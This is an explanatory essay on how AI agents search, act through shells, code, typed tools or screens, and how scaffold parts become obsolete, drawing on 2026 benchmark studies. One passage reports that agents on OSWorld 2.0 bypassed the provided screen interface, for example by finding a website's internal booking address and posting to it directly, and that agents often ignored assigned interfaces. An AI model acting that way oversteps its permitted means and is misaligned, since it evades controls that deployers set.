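Several designs from 2026 keep the index and let the model control it. Mistral gives the model five tools. One searches the existing index, and the other four open a document, move to a page or section, read it, and grep within it. Adding those four tools raised GLM-5.2's accuracy on the company filings from about 79% with repeated searching alone to 86%. The model also used a third fewer tokens because it made fewer broad searches. Mistral still recommends one-shot retrieval for short documents, predictable questions and very high volumes.

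*DR-DCI* (2026) lets the agent call a retriever to pull documents into a local folder, where it can use terminal tools on them. This method stayed effective as the collection grew from 100,000 to 10 million documents, while terminal search of the full collection became unstable. In *A New Role for Relevance* (2026), the embedding model ranks the documents and a text search scans them in that order, so likely matches appear first. The model can still read any document, because the ranking only changes the search order.

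### How much of a score belongs to the retriever

An evaluation that supplies its own search tool measures the model and the tool together. Chen and colleagues fixed the document collection to separate their effects. GPT-4.1 scored 14.6% with BM25, a standard keyword search engine, and 35.4% with a vector index. When they put all the relevant documents into its prompt, it scored 93.5%. Someone who saw only the BM25 score could easily and mistakenly conclude that GPT-4.1 cannot do this sort of reasoning.

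The choice of retriever can also change which model looks better. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than Claude Opus 4 with BM25 (19.0% to 15.5%), but Opus scored higher with the vector index (36.1% to 28.7%). The gap between GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B was 25 points when they had to search the vector index but only 10 when they received the right documents, so most of the gap came from how well they searched.

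Even a retriever's settings can lower a model's score by many points. BM25 gives a document more credit the more often it contains a query word, but with diminishing returns. For a document of average length, the credit is proportional to *f* / (*f* + k₁), where *f* is the word's number of occurrences and k₁ is a setting. At the default k₁ of 0.9, twenty occurrences count only 1.8 times as much as one. At 25, they count 11.6 times as much, which suits long web documents, where a single mention may mean nothing. Hsu and colleagues raised k₁ to 25 and increased the penalty for long documents, and GPT-5.4's accuracy on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions rose from 64% to 82%. They chose the settings using questions from the same benchmark, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere. With this tuning and better tools for browsing results, GPT-5 reached 74.6% using BM25, compared with 58.3% in the earlier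 BM25 set-up and 73.0% with the vector index. Comparing only the two earlier scores would have made keyword search look inferior.

The problem goes back at least to *SWE-bench* (2023), which tests whether models can repair real software. Its first version used BM25 to choose which files a model saw. Models did better when they were given the files that the correct repair had changed, but the best score, 4.8% for Claude 2, was still low by today's standards.

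Evaluators can do the same check by running a test once with the relevant documents already in the prompt and comparing the score with the ordinary one. The gap gives a rough estimate of how much a better search tool could add, and for GPT-4.1 it was large. The estimate isn't a strict upper limit, because a model might find useful documents that nobody labelled, and long prompts cause problems of their own. Qwen3-32B, for example, failed 6% of the questions because the documents overflowed its context window. Still, if the gap is large, the ordinary score may soon be out of date.

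### What a forecaster could have inferred in 2023

By the end of 2023, some working systems already let models run their own searches, and *SWE-bench* had shown that fixed retrieval lowered models' scores. A careful forecaster could have predicted that models would take over deciding when to search, how to word a query, whether a passage was relevant and when to stop. These decisions all depend on understanding language, which was the ability improving fastest. A program outside the model could only follow rules or call a weaker model.

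Predicting which search tool the model would use was much harder. In an interview, *Why Grep Beat Embeddings in Our SWE-Bench Agent (Lessons from Augment)*, Colin Flaherty, who helped build a leading coding agent at the company Augment, says grep and a file-finding command were enough because the agent kept trying until something worked. This surprised him, because he had made the obvious prediction that embedding models, which were improving, would replace plain text search.

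Repeated tries help a search just as they raise a pass@10 score. A crude tool that finds the right passage on one try in five would find it about 89% of the time in ten independent tries, while a far better tool with a 60% success rate would do worse if it got only one. This overstates the benefit for real queries, because a model that has misunderstood the question will tend to fail in the same way each time. Still, a forecaster who had considered what would happen once models could make ten tries might have been less confident that embeddings would win.

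Models still need a way to narrow down a large collection before reading it, because greater intelligence doesn't change the size of the collection or the price of tokens. Flaherty expects embeddings to remain necessary for very large codebases and for loosely worded material such as chat messages. But models are no longer restricted to reading the chunks they receive. That rule existed mainly because context windows were short and models could not be trusted to look further.

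The safest prediction for the next few years is that capable agents will choose their own queries and read documents directly. Whether they use grep, an index or both will probably depend on the size of the collection, how often it changes and how much each answer may cost. A forecast that specifies a search tool without these conditions is likely to be wrong for many of the agents it covers.

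## Predicting whether models will act through command lines, code or purpose-built tools

Once an agent has found what it needs, it usually has to change something. It can run a shell command, write a program, call a tool with labelled inputs, or click on a screen. An evaluator must choose at least one of these methods for a test, and a company that deploys the same model a year later may choose another.

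### One job through four interfaces

Suppose the agent from the earlier repair job has fixed the booking function and must now send the fix to the project's page on GitHub, a website that hosts code. It has to create a branch (a separate line of work), commit the fix to that branch, and open a pull request, which asks the maintainers to accept it.

With a shell, the agent can do all of this in one line:

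`git switch -c fix-nights && git commit -am "Count last day" && git push -u origin fix-nights && gh pr create --fill`

The model needs one turn to write the line and another to read the result. A misremembered option or a stray quotation mark can stop the line partway, leaving a branch but no pull request. Other mistakes produce no error. The `-a` in this line covers only files git already tracks, so the pull request would omit any new file the agent had written.

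The agent could instead write a short Python script that runs the same steps, checks each result and prints a one-line summary. This has little benefit for a single pull request. But if thirty projects needed the same fix, the script could loop through all of them in one turn, without the intermediate output entering the model's context. A bug in the loop could also repeat the same mistake thirty times before the model received any output.

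A purpose-built tool for this job might be `create_pull_request`, with typed fields for the title and the branch. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a standard way for a service to publish such tools so that any compatible scaffold can offer them. With purpose-built tools, the job would probably take three calls and a closing message. The scaffold can reject a call with a missing field before running it, but the agent can't perform an operation that nobody has published as a tool.

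In screen-based computer use, the model receives a screenshot, chooses where to click or what to type, and receives another screenshot. Here it would paste the corrected code into GitHub's web editor and complete the forms, perhaps in fifteen actions. A click can land on the wrong control, or the page can change after the screenshot.

Re-sending the transcript makes longer runs disproportionately expensive, as in the repair job, and the scaffold also re-sends its instructions and tool descriptions every turn. If these take *c* tokens, they add *nc* to the earlier formula, so *n* turns of *k* tokens each use *nc* + *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 input tokens. With *c* = 10,000 and *k* = 1,000, two turns in the shell use 23,000 tokens, four through MCP use 50,000, and sixteen on the screen use 296,000. Actual bills rise more slowly because providers charge less for text they have recently processed.

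### Typed tools against commands

These numbers are only illustrative. Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, measured a similar job, six operations on a private GitHub repository, with seven scaffolds and five models. They inspected the repository after each run instead of trusting the agent's report. In thirteen cases, the same model in the same scaffold finished the job with both MCP and the command line. MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many input tokens as the command line, with a median of 0.93. The team ran each configuration only once in the main experiment and calls the token comparison inconclusive. Each interface failed in three of 19 runs.

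Two minimal scaffolds, pi and Tau, cannot use MCP. They completed all eight of their runs with git, GitHub's command-line program and a shell, using a median of around 15,000 tokens. The other five scaffolds used 5 to 28 times as many, even when they were also limited to the command line. Much of a scaffold's token use comes from what it sends regardless of the task. Claude Code, for example, describes 27 built-in tools and uses about 22,000 tokens before the task begins.

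GitHub's MCP server adds descriptions of 44 more tools. Four scaffolds sent all of these descriptions every turn and used a median of 217,000 tokens on MCP runs. A fifth, Hermes, fetched descriptions only when the model asked for them and used 71,000. But Hermes also used fewer tokens than three of those four on runs without MCP, so fetching on demand may explain only part of the difference. Alier Forment and colleagues also found that agents frequently ignored the interface they had been assigned, so comparing interfaces requires recording which tools the agents actually called.

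Shi, Pang and Li (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*. They built an MCP-style interface of typed tools and a command-style interface from the same list of permitted actions, and ran both through the same software. Six models then tried simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments. Commands scored higher in ten of the 18 pairings of model and task set, and typed tools in eight. The median gap was about 4 points. The largest was for Qwen3-14B, which scored 56.7% on the household tasks with commands and 20.1% with typed tools. On the shopping tasks, though, the same model did better with typed tools, by 64.4% to 59.5%. The scores of DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the strongest model on two of the three sets of tasks, never differed by more than 4 points between the two interfaces.

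Unlike a real shell, the command interface in that study accepted only registered commands, so the models could not chain programs together or draw much on what they knew about git or grep. The result shows that notation alone can change a score, especially for weaker models, but it doesn't show how much a model gains from a real shell.

Models lost some of their score on actions that they had chosen correctly but expressed badly. Shi and colleagues tried having the model commit to an action first. If the wording of the action failed, the scaffold asked the model to correct only the wording. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved in all six settings, by up to 9.0 points. An evaluator who assumed those failures showed a lack of ability would have underestimated the model.

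### Six tool sets with similar powers

*The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026), a study from Purdue, Microsoft Research and the University of Chicago, used a real shell. Three models made ten attempts at each of 65 software repairs with each of six tool sets, for a total of 11,700 runs. The baseline was a shell alone. Three other sets added either simple typed tools for searching, viewing and editing files, a search tool that takes questions in plain English, or a tool for recording hypotheses. A fifth added a scratchpad, and the sixth replaced the shell with Python. The team tried to give all six sets similar capabilities. For instance, the plain-English search used a second copy of the model to run shell searches, rather than an index.

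Each model succeeded in a broadly similar share of attempts across the six tool sets, but its consistency differed more. The team measured consistency with pass^k, the probability that *k* attempts at the same task all succeed. For a task solved in *s* of *n* attempts, this is C(*s*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. An agent that solves a task in nine of ten attempts has a pass^5 of 126/252, or 50%, and a pass^9 of 10%. The table gives pass^9 for four of the tool sets.

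| Model | Shell only | Shell and simple typed tools | Shell and plain-English search | Python only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 2.0% | 9.4% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26.6% | 28.0% | 23.5% | 24.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 28.3% | 29.5% | 25.2% |

The simple typed tools were the only addition that improved consistency for all three models. The study's headline figure, an improvement of up to 4.7 times, is Qwen's rise from 2.0% to 9.4%. When the team ran 30 attempts instead of ten, Qwen rose from 2.7% to 8.7%, or about 3.2 times. Kimi's gain of 1.4 percentage points equals less than one task out of 65, although it also persisted with 30 attempts.

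Qwen seems to have gained most because it made more errors in handling files and commands when it had only a shell, at 3.11 per run compared with 0.35 for Kimi and 0.54 for Sonnet. The typed tools cut its broken edits from 1.64 per run to 0.19 and its malformed commands from 0.96 to 0.01. They also raised its errors about targets, such as paths to files that don't exist, from 0.52 to 0.97, perhaps because the stricter tools caught mistakes that had gone undetected in the shell. A model that rarely makes file and command errors has little to gain from tools that prevent them, so the advantage of typed tools will probably shrink as models improve.

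Agents with plain-English search opened over 11% more of the relevant files, because their first queries varied more between attempts. They also opened more irrelevant files, and their final repairs were hardly more varied. The scratchpad and the hypothesis tool had little effect, since the models mostly used them to write down reasoning they would have produced anyway.

Python gave the largest savings, with 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% fewer tokens than the shell at a similar success rate. The token saving is plausible given the formula for re-sent text. If every step added the same amount of text, 41.6% fewer steps would reduce the growing part of the total by 1 − 0.584², or about 66%. The actual saving would be smaller if a block of Python is longer than a typical command, or if the fixed instructions are long. Xu and colleagues also found that 97 of 100 sampled Python actions did things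 that the shell-only agents could already do, so the saving came mainly from bundling operations. However, pass^5 for Qwen, the weakest model, fell from 4.6% to 1.6% when it had only Python.

### A full toolset, a shell or code alone

Developers of coding agents have made three claims that seem to contradict each other. SWE-agent, a 2024 scaffold, scored 10.7 points higher on SWE-bench with purpose-built search and editing commands than with a plain shell. Mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines that offers only a shell, later scored over 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of the benchmark. Companies including Anthropic and Cloudflare reported that agents can use 98% or 99% fewer tokens when they call tools by writing code.

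In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) compared all three approaches. They ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 under three conditions: with the agent's normal tools, with a shell but no editing tools, and with a single tool that runs Python and shell code. The shell condition kept some tools for reading and searching files, so it was slightly less minimal than mini-SWE-agent. The tasks were 93 synthetic computation problems that the team wrote and 100 code repairs from SWE-bench Mini. Each agent attempted every task three times under each condition. The table compares code alone with whichever of the other two was cheaper.

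| Tasks | Agent | Change in cost with code alone | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | −24.6% | 0.0 points |
| Computation | Codex | −6.7% (not significant) | +2.5 points |
| Repairs | Claude Code | +14.4% (not significant) | −1.7 points |
| Repairs | Codex | −19.9% | +0.3 points |

None of the differences in success rate was statistically significant. Even the two clear savings had medians of only 2.3 cents per computation task for Claude Code and 9.2 cents per repair for Codex.

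Claude Code's higher cost on repairs seems to have two causes. Without an editing tool, it had to write each change as a script, and it produced 40% more output tokens. The increase was larger on tasks that needed more editing. It also spent heavily on runs that failed. On the 49 repairs that it completed in most attempts under all three conditions, the cost difference was only 4.1%. Codex saved money because one script could do the work of several tool calls and print only what the model needed. The 99th-percentile output length fell from about 40,000 characters to 17,000.

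The researchers could not disable Codex's editing tool directly, so they told the model not to use it. The model almost always complied, but their check would not count equivalent edits that an agent can make through the shell.

SWE-agent's result may be out of date. Purpose-built commands helped the models of 2024, but removing the equivalent tools from Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5 barely changed their success rates. The claimed savings of 98% or 99% apply to large sets of tools for outside services such as Salesforce and Google Drive, so they are weak evidence about editing files on the agent's own computer.

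The two experiments gave different results for Claude on software repairs. Sonnet 4.5 used fewer tokens with Python than with a shell, but Sonnet 4.6 used more tokens with code alone than with Claude Code's normal tools, at least in the average run. The comparisons had different baselines, and Claude Code's editing tool already handles the one operation that is awkward to write as a script. Forecasters who predict that code will use fewer tokens therefore have to specify which tools they are comparing it with.

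### Two bets about the future

Jessy Lin, an AI researcher, described two bets about agents in a November 2024 essay. One is that models will learn to use existing software interfaces designed for people. The other is that companies will rebuild their software for models. Two years later, there is evidence for both.

The evidence for the first bet is how quickly models have learned to use screens. OSWorld tests agents on desktop tasks that take a person about two minutes. Dong (2026) reports in *OSWorld-Pro* that Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4% on OSWorld and 75.7% on a newer benchmark of over 300 tasks that grades each stage of the work.

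In June 2026, XLANG Lab and its collaborators released *OSWorld 2.0*, with 108 much longer tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim through an old web portal, using receipts, emails and bank records. Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Those two scores can be compared with each other, but comparing them with the 20.6% would be risky because the benchmark reports both full completion and partial credit, which differed by 34 points for Claude Opus 4.8.

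OpenAI is betting that models will operate software through the same interfaces people use. *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Astra is meant to work across websites and desktop programs much as a person does, so that developers don't have to build an integration for every application. In November, the company announced further improvements in computer use in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

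A high score on a screen-based test doesn't necessarily show that an agent can use a screen. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) gives examples from OSWorld 2.0. To book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 read the website's source code, found the internal address that receives reservations and sent the booking there directly. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus both bought a train ticket the same way. GPT-5.5 also combined two images with a Python script instead of using the image editor provided. Steelman Labs says agents bypassed the interface on most of the tasks. It is developing a model for controlling screens, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise this, but its examples are specific.

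Steelman Labs thinks agents use command lines, code and purpose-built tools because they are bad at clicking. *OSWorld 2.0* argues that basic screen control is no longer the main problem. In its analysis, agents forgot constraints, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped checks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 failed runs from five benchmarks. About 15% were not genuine failures, because the task was broken or the grader had rejected a good answer. Among the rest, it also found that planning and checking caused more failures than execution did. But if agents avoid difficult clicks, failure counts will understate how bad they are at clicking, and Dong still lists click mistakes among the important ways that models fail. Planning probably matters more on average, but tasks that depend on fast or precise use of the screen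 may be an exception.

The best evidence for the second bet is how widely developers have adopted MCP. Five of the seven scaffolds that Alier Forment and colleagues tested support it, and GitHub publishes its own server. Stack Overflow's October 2025 article *AI agents will succeed because one tool is better than ten* describes a wider push to build MCP servers around existing software. Adoption shows that companies are willing to publish tools for models, but not that agents need them, and pi and Tau did the GitHub job without any.

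The command line doesn't fit neatly into either bet, because it was designed for people but consists entirely of text, which suits a language model very well. SyFI TraceLab, a collection of agent records at the University of Washington, contains 743,819 tool calls by Claude and Codex agents, and 56.9% of them launched shell commands. The share would presumably be lower for office work. Zach Lloyd, who runs the terminal company Warp, told Stack Overflow that terminals already support long-running tasks and multitasking, which agents need, but that he did not know whether developers would settle on them.

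The two bets are compatible. Better screen skills let an agent use software that nobody has adapted for it, while a published tool can save it dozens of clicks. An agent that has a screen, a shell and MCP tools will often switch between them within one task. As the hotel booking shows, a test that supplies a screen without blocking scripting measures how well the agent does with both, so its score may not predict performance at a company that blocks scripting.

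### Forecasting one interface

A useful forecast specifies a task and a date. Suppose a company has an expenses portal like the one in OSWorld 2.0, with no published tools for agents, and wants to know how agents will file claims through it in mid-2028. It could compare the possible interfaces on generality, cost, training data, ease of checking and permissions.

Generality is how much of the task an interface can cover. The screen covers everything an employee can do in the portal. A shell or a script can read the receipts and add up the amounts, but it can submit the claim only through an endpoint the portal exposes. An MCP tool could submit the claim if the portal's vendor built one.

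The number of tokens per action matters mainly because it affects how many tokens a finished claim takes. If a successful attempt uses *S* tokens, a failed one uses *F*, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, one success takes an expected *S* + *F*(1 − *p*)/*p* tokens. In the GitHub experiment, failed runs used about twice as many tokens as successful ones, and setting *F* = 2*S* simplifies the expression to *S*(2/*p* − 1). A screen agent that uses 300,000 tokens per successful attempt and succeeds 80% of the time would then need 450,000 tokens per finished claim. A typed tool that uses 50,000 and succeeds 95% of the time would need about 55,000. This assumes that attempts are independent and that somebody notices the failures.

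On training data, the screen has an advantage over a new tool. Models have seen a great many web forms, and developers can build imitation websites for practice, with automatic scoring. The shell has an even larger supply, including decades of manuals and tutorials. A tool published in 2027 would start with none, although a clear description and ordinary field names would make up for much of that. (Developers can also train a model on their own tools, which complicates this comparison.)

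Expense claims are easier to check with the typed tool, because software can compare the amount, date and currency with the receipt before submitting anything, and reject a claim above the employee's limit. If the agent fills in the form on screen, it or a supervisor would have to inspect the form on the final page. A script that sends data straight to the portal could skip checks that the form normally makes.

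Permissions can override all the other factors. The company would probably let an agent log in with an employee's restricted account, since that grants no new powers. It might allow scripts in a sandbox that holds only receipts. It would have good reason to forbid calls to the portal's undocumented internal address, even though a capable agent could find that address and save tokens by using it.

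A reasonable forecast is about 60% that agents will read the receipts with code and submit through the screen, 30% that they will submit through a purpose-built tool, and 10% that they will do something else. The main uncertainty is whether the vendor will publish a tool, which depends more on its customers than on the models. If the vendor announces one, the first two probabilities should roughly swap. The company should therefore test its agent on the screen with a code sandbox, block the internal address, and run a second version of the test with a mock submission tool, so that it already has a relevant score if the vendor releases a real one.

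## Sorting the temporary parts of a scaffold from the lasting ones

Besides providing an interface, the expenses agent's scaffold determines when to shorten the transcript, whether the model must write a plan, what checks its work and which actions are forbidden. A model released in 2028 may not need some of these parts but may need others as much as today's models do.

Engineers at Anthropic have suggested a way to tell a scaffold's temporary parts from its lasting ones. One of them, Prithvi Rajasekaran, wrote in March 2026 that each part "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own". For example, an instruction to run the tests before submitting is based on the assumption that the model would otherwise forget. If a later model remembers anyway, the instruction only uses up tokens. A part can also do harm once its assumption is false, for instance by interrupting a model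 that would have worked better uninterrupted.

### Context resets and sprints

Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up long tasks before they were finished as it neared what it took to be its context limit, a habit Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction did not fix this, because the same agent carried on with a shortened history. The engineers therefore added context resets, in which the scaffold cleared the window and started a fresh agent with a handoff file describing the work so far and the next steps. This kept the work going, but each reset took extra time and tokens, and the new agent relied on the file being complete.

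Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that when the engineers ran the same scaffold with Claude Opus 4.5, the model no longer stopped early and the resets had become "dead weight". Rajasekaran removed them and let the agents work in one continuous session, using compaction to handle the growing transcript. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, which needed the resets, in September 2025 and Opus 4.5 that November, so the resets were obsolete for the newer model after about two months. The company did not publish scores with and without resets for either model. Opus is also its more powerful line, so the change may be partly due to the type of model as well as its later release.

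Another assumption concerned how much work a model could keep in order at once. Rajasekaran had built a three-agent scaffold for writing whole applications. A planner expanded a short request into a specification, a generator wrote the code, and an evaluator clicked through the running program to look for bugs. The generator worked in sprints of one feature each, and before each sprint it agreed with the evaluator on what would count as finished. Given a one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games, the planner specified 16 features over ten sprints. The run with Opus 4.5 cost over 20 times as much as a single-agent run, but the single agent's game did not respond to the controls.

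With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran removed the sprints, and the generator worked coherently for over two hours on a music program. He kept the planner because the generator built less without it. The evaluator now checked the work only at the end of a build. It was unnecessary for work that Opus 4.6 did reliably alone, but it still caught real gaps in the music program, such as a record button that switched on without capturing any sound. This is one engineer's account of a few builds. The model changed at about the same time as the scaffold, and he reports no run of Opus 4.6 with sprints for comparison.

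Rajasekaran argues that the space of useful scaffold designs "doesn't shrink as models improve. Instead, it moves", because a model that can do more alone makes it worth building scaffolds for harder tasks. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) makes the same argument about mathematics, where stronger models take over the simpler parts of a scaffold and make more ambitious ones possible.

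Compaction seems to have become more useful as models improved. On BrowseComp, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% regardless of its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same set-up. Anthropic attributes this to the newer models being better at choosing what to remember. But it does not give their scores without compaction, and some of the rise must come from their being better at the task in general. The possibility still matters to forecasters because an old scaffold can hold back a new model by lacking parts that earlier models could not have used, as well as by keeping parts the new model no longer needs.

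### Models trained inside a scaffold

Developers now train models inside scaffolds, whereas the argument so far is based on the assumption that people add the scaffold to a finished model. A model can adapt to a whole scaffold just as it can to a single tool interface, so a part of the scaffold could remain useful or even become more useful.

In July 2026 the programmer Armin Ronacher described a possible case in *Better Models*. Pi, one of the minimal scaffolds from the GitHub experiment, has an editing tool that accepts a list of replacements, each with an old text and a new text. Opus 4.8 sometimes added a made-up field, such as `requireUnique`. In the failed calls that Ronacher inspected, the replacement was exactly correct, but Pi rejected the call because of the extra field and prompted the model to try again.

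The failure rate was about 20% when he continued one user's session. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the transcript halved the rate. Turning on a strict mode, which appears to prevent the model from generating fields the tool does not define, eliminated the failures. A fresh request to edit a file never triggered the problem. Sonnet 5 also had the problem, but none of the older Claude models did, and neither did the OpenAI Codex models he tested. The 20% therefore applies to one kind of session and is weak evidence of how often Opus 4.8 fails in general.

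Ronacher's "strongest hypothesis" is that training is the cause. Claude Code uses a simpler editing tool, which takes one old text, one new text and an optional setting. It also silently discards unknown fields. If Anthropic trained the newer models in Claude Code or something like it, a call with a stray field would still have succeeded and earned its reward, so training would have done little to discourage the habit. The hypothesis fits the pattern of failures well, but Anthropic's training is not public, so nobody outside the company can check it.

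Open models offer better evidence because their training is partly known. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) ran four fine-tuned models and two of their base models on SWE-bench Verified in four scaffolds. Two of the fine-tuned models, SWE-Lego and Nebius, were trained on runs in OpenHands, the scaffold that produces most open training data of this kind.

| Model | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
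|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0% | 8.0% | 18.4% | 23.2% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6% | 37.6% | 8.4% | 44.2% |
| SERA-32B | 54.2% | 26.4% | 35.8% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 15.6% | 26.2% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 25.2% | 14.0% | 27.6% | 26.8% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7% | 20.4% | 35.8% | 46.0% |

Every fine-tuned model's score dropped on at least one scaffold outside its training. SWE-Lego scored 8.4% on OpenCode, mostly because its tool calls were in a format OpenCode could not parse, and most runs contained no usable action. Nex-N1's score still dropped sharply on two of the scaffolds, even though it had trained on runs in several formats.

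"Lost ground" here means scoring lower than on OpenHands. In 15 of the 16 cases, the fine-tuned model still beat its base model on the same scaffold. Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the divergence to fine-tuning because the base models' scores vary by at most 21 points, while the fine-tuned models' scores vary by 28 to 44. But the base models' scores are lower, so they have less room to vary. The base Qwen3-32B's best score is 3.6 times its worst, a larger ratio than for three of the four fine-tuned models. The figures clearly show that skill gained in one scaffold carries over only in part, but they are weaker evidence that training makes a model more sensitive to scaffolds.

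Thangarajah and colleagues trace the problem to planning, by which they mean how each scaffold divides the work and when it moves from exploring to editing. To test this, they fine-tuned another model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on 576 successful Claude Code runs that included a written plan. When they did not ask for a plan at test time, the model's score rose by 10.0 points in Claude Code but by only 1.6 in OpenCode and 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent. They acknowledge that scaffolds also differ in tool formats and context handling, and that their experiment does not fully separate these from planning.

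Results from other experiments vary in how much of a model's training carries over to a new scaffold. In *Orchard* (2026), models scored between 53.5% and 57.9% in the scaffold used for training and between 19.0% and 28.0% in a different one. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), training in the ZeroClaw scaffold raised a model's score by 13.5 points there, and by 3.3 points in OpenClaw and 4.6 points in Codex, which were both new to the model.

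A model can also score lower in its developer's own scaffold than in a simpler one. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) gave agents office tasks, such as compiling an exam timetable from emails and a course website, and varied how much text they had to search. With 128,000 tokens of material, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 34.0% in a plain ReAct loop. Letting it call tools by writing code, like the code-only agents in the last section, raised the score to 40.0% with the researchers' version of this feature and to 49.3% with Anthropic's. But in Anthropic's full agent framework, the model scored 26.7%.

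Zeng and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's version of code-based tool calling is closer to the scaffold in which the company trained Claude. They can't confirm this because Anthropic hasn't published the details, and its version may simply be better software. The gap is only seven tasks out of 75. They also found that the framework encouraged the model to delegate work to sub-agents, which the model did badly. On some tasks it started many sub-agents without giving them the tools they needed. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a model performs best in its developer's own scaffold.

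Dependence on a scaffold may be temporary, since developers have begun to train against it. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes "format overfitting", in which a model trained in one scaffold makes many more unreadable tool calls once the format changes. KAT-Coder's developers responded by varying the scaffold during training. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this kind of variety in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They made three versions each of the system prompt, the tool interface, the form of the results, the context management and the workflow, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible scaffolds. They trained models in 18 of these and tested them in 18 others and in Claude Code.

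Models trained this way beat models trained in a single scaffold in all 24 comparisons, by average margins of 3 to 9 points depending on the model and the training method. The models were small, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, but if leading developers train theirs the same way, the drops in *DCAS* will be a poor guide to the models of 2028. Ronacher's report is a reason not to assume that newer models will adapt better, because he had found Opus 4.5 exceptionally good at adapting to unfamiliar editing tools, and the trouble appeared in its successors.

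### The removal test

A forecaster can test whether a part is temporary in four steps:

1. Name the limitation that the part compensates for, specifically enough that someone could find it in a transcript.
2. Run the model with and without the part on the same tasks, leaving everything else alone.
3. Repeat this for successive models and record the change in score each time.
4. Extrapolate the change to the next model.

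In the earlier notation, if *e* is the full scaffold and *e* − *j* is the scaffold without part *j*, the value of that part to model *m* is Δⱼ(*m*) = s(*m*, *e*) − s(*m*, *e* − *j*). The forecast is about how Δⱼ changes from one model to the next, which can't be determined from a rise in the overall score alone.

In this invented example, a scaffold makes the agent write a checklist before its first edit because older models forgot parts of the task. A tester runs three models, released six months apart, on 200 repair jobs.

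| Model (invented) | With checklist | Without checklist | Value of checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 28% | 12 points |
| B | 55% | 47% | 8 points |
| C | 68% | 64% | 4 points |

If the checklist's value, shown in the last column, keeps falling in a straight line, it will reach zero with the next model. If it shrinks by a constant proportion instead, about 2 points will remain. The tester could reasonably predict that the checklist will soon add little.

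The prediction is less certain than the table makes it look. If *d* is the share of tasks on which one version succeeds and the other fails, the standard error of Δ over *n* tasks is about √((*d* − Δ²)/*n*). With *d* at 20% and 200 tasks, this is roughly 3 points. The 95% range is then about −2 to 10 points for model C, and about −1 to 17 for the apparent 8-point decline between A and C. Cutting the standard error to 1 point would take around 2,000 tasks, so a forecaster should also read the transcripts. If model C writes no checklist but no longer forgets anything, that is a different kind of evidence that this part of the scaffold is no longer needed.

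Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a removal test with real models in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. They used three sizes of Nemotron-3, an open model family, as a stand-in for successive releases, and also tested one model from Mistral. They removed either a planning part, which keeps an up-to-date plan in the model's context, or the typed tools for files and the web, leaving the model with a shell. The table shows how many points each part added on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

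| Model | Planning, SWE-bench | Planning, Terminal-Bench | Typed tools, SWE-bench | Typed tools, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | +11.6 | +4.5 | +15.0 | +10.1 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | −2.6 | 0.0 | +1.6 | +4.5 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | −2.0 | −1.1 | −3.6 | −5.6 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | −0.4 | −2.3 | +23.2 | −6.7 |

The transcripts explain the planning results. Without the planning part, the smallest model's median run on SWE-bench lasted only five turns, and 69% of its runs ended before it had edited anything. The largest model almost always made an edit either way, but with a plan it spent less effort on redundant checks afterwards, and its cost per task fell by about 30%. Someone who recorded only scores would have concluded that planning was useless for the largest model, because it saved money without improving the score.

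Mistral's model needed typed tools badly on SWE-bench but did better without them on Terminal-Bench, so "strong" and "weak" are too crude as descriptions of a model. Fan and colleagues note that size is an imperfect proxy for capability and that they ran each task only once per setting. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of the smallest model's shell-only runs ended after it called tools that the scaffold had removed, so the typed tools were making up for a learned habit as much as for a lack of skill with the shell.

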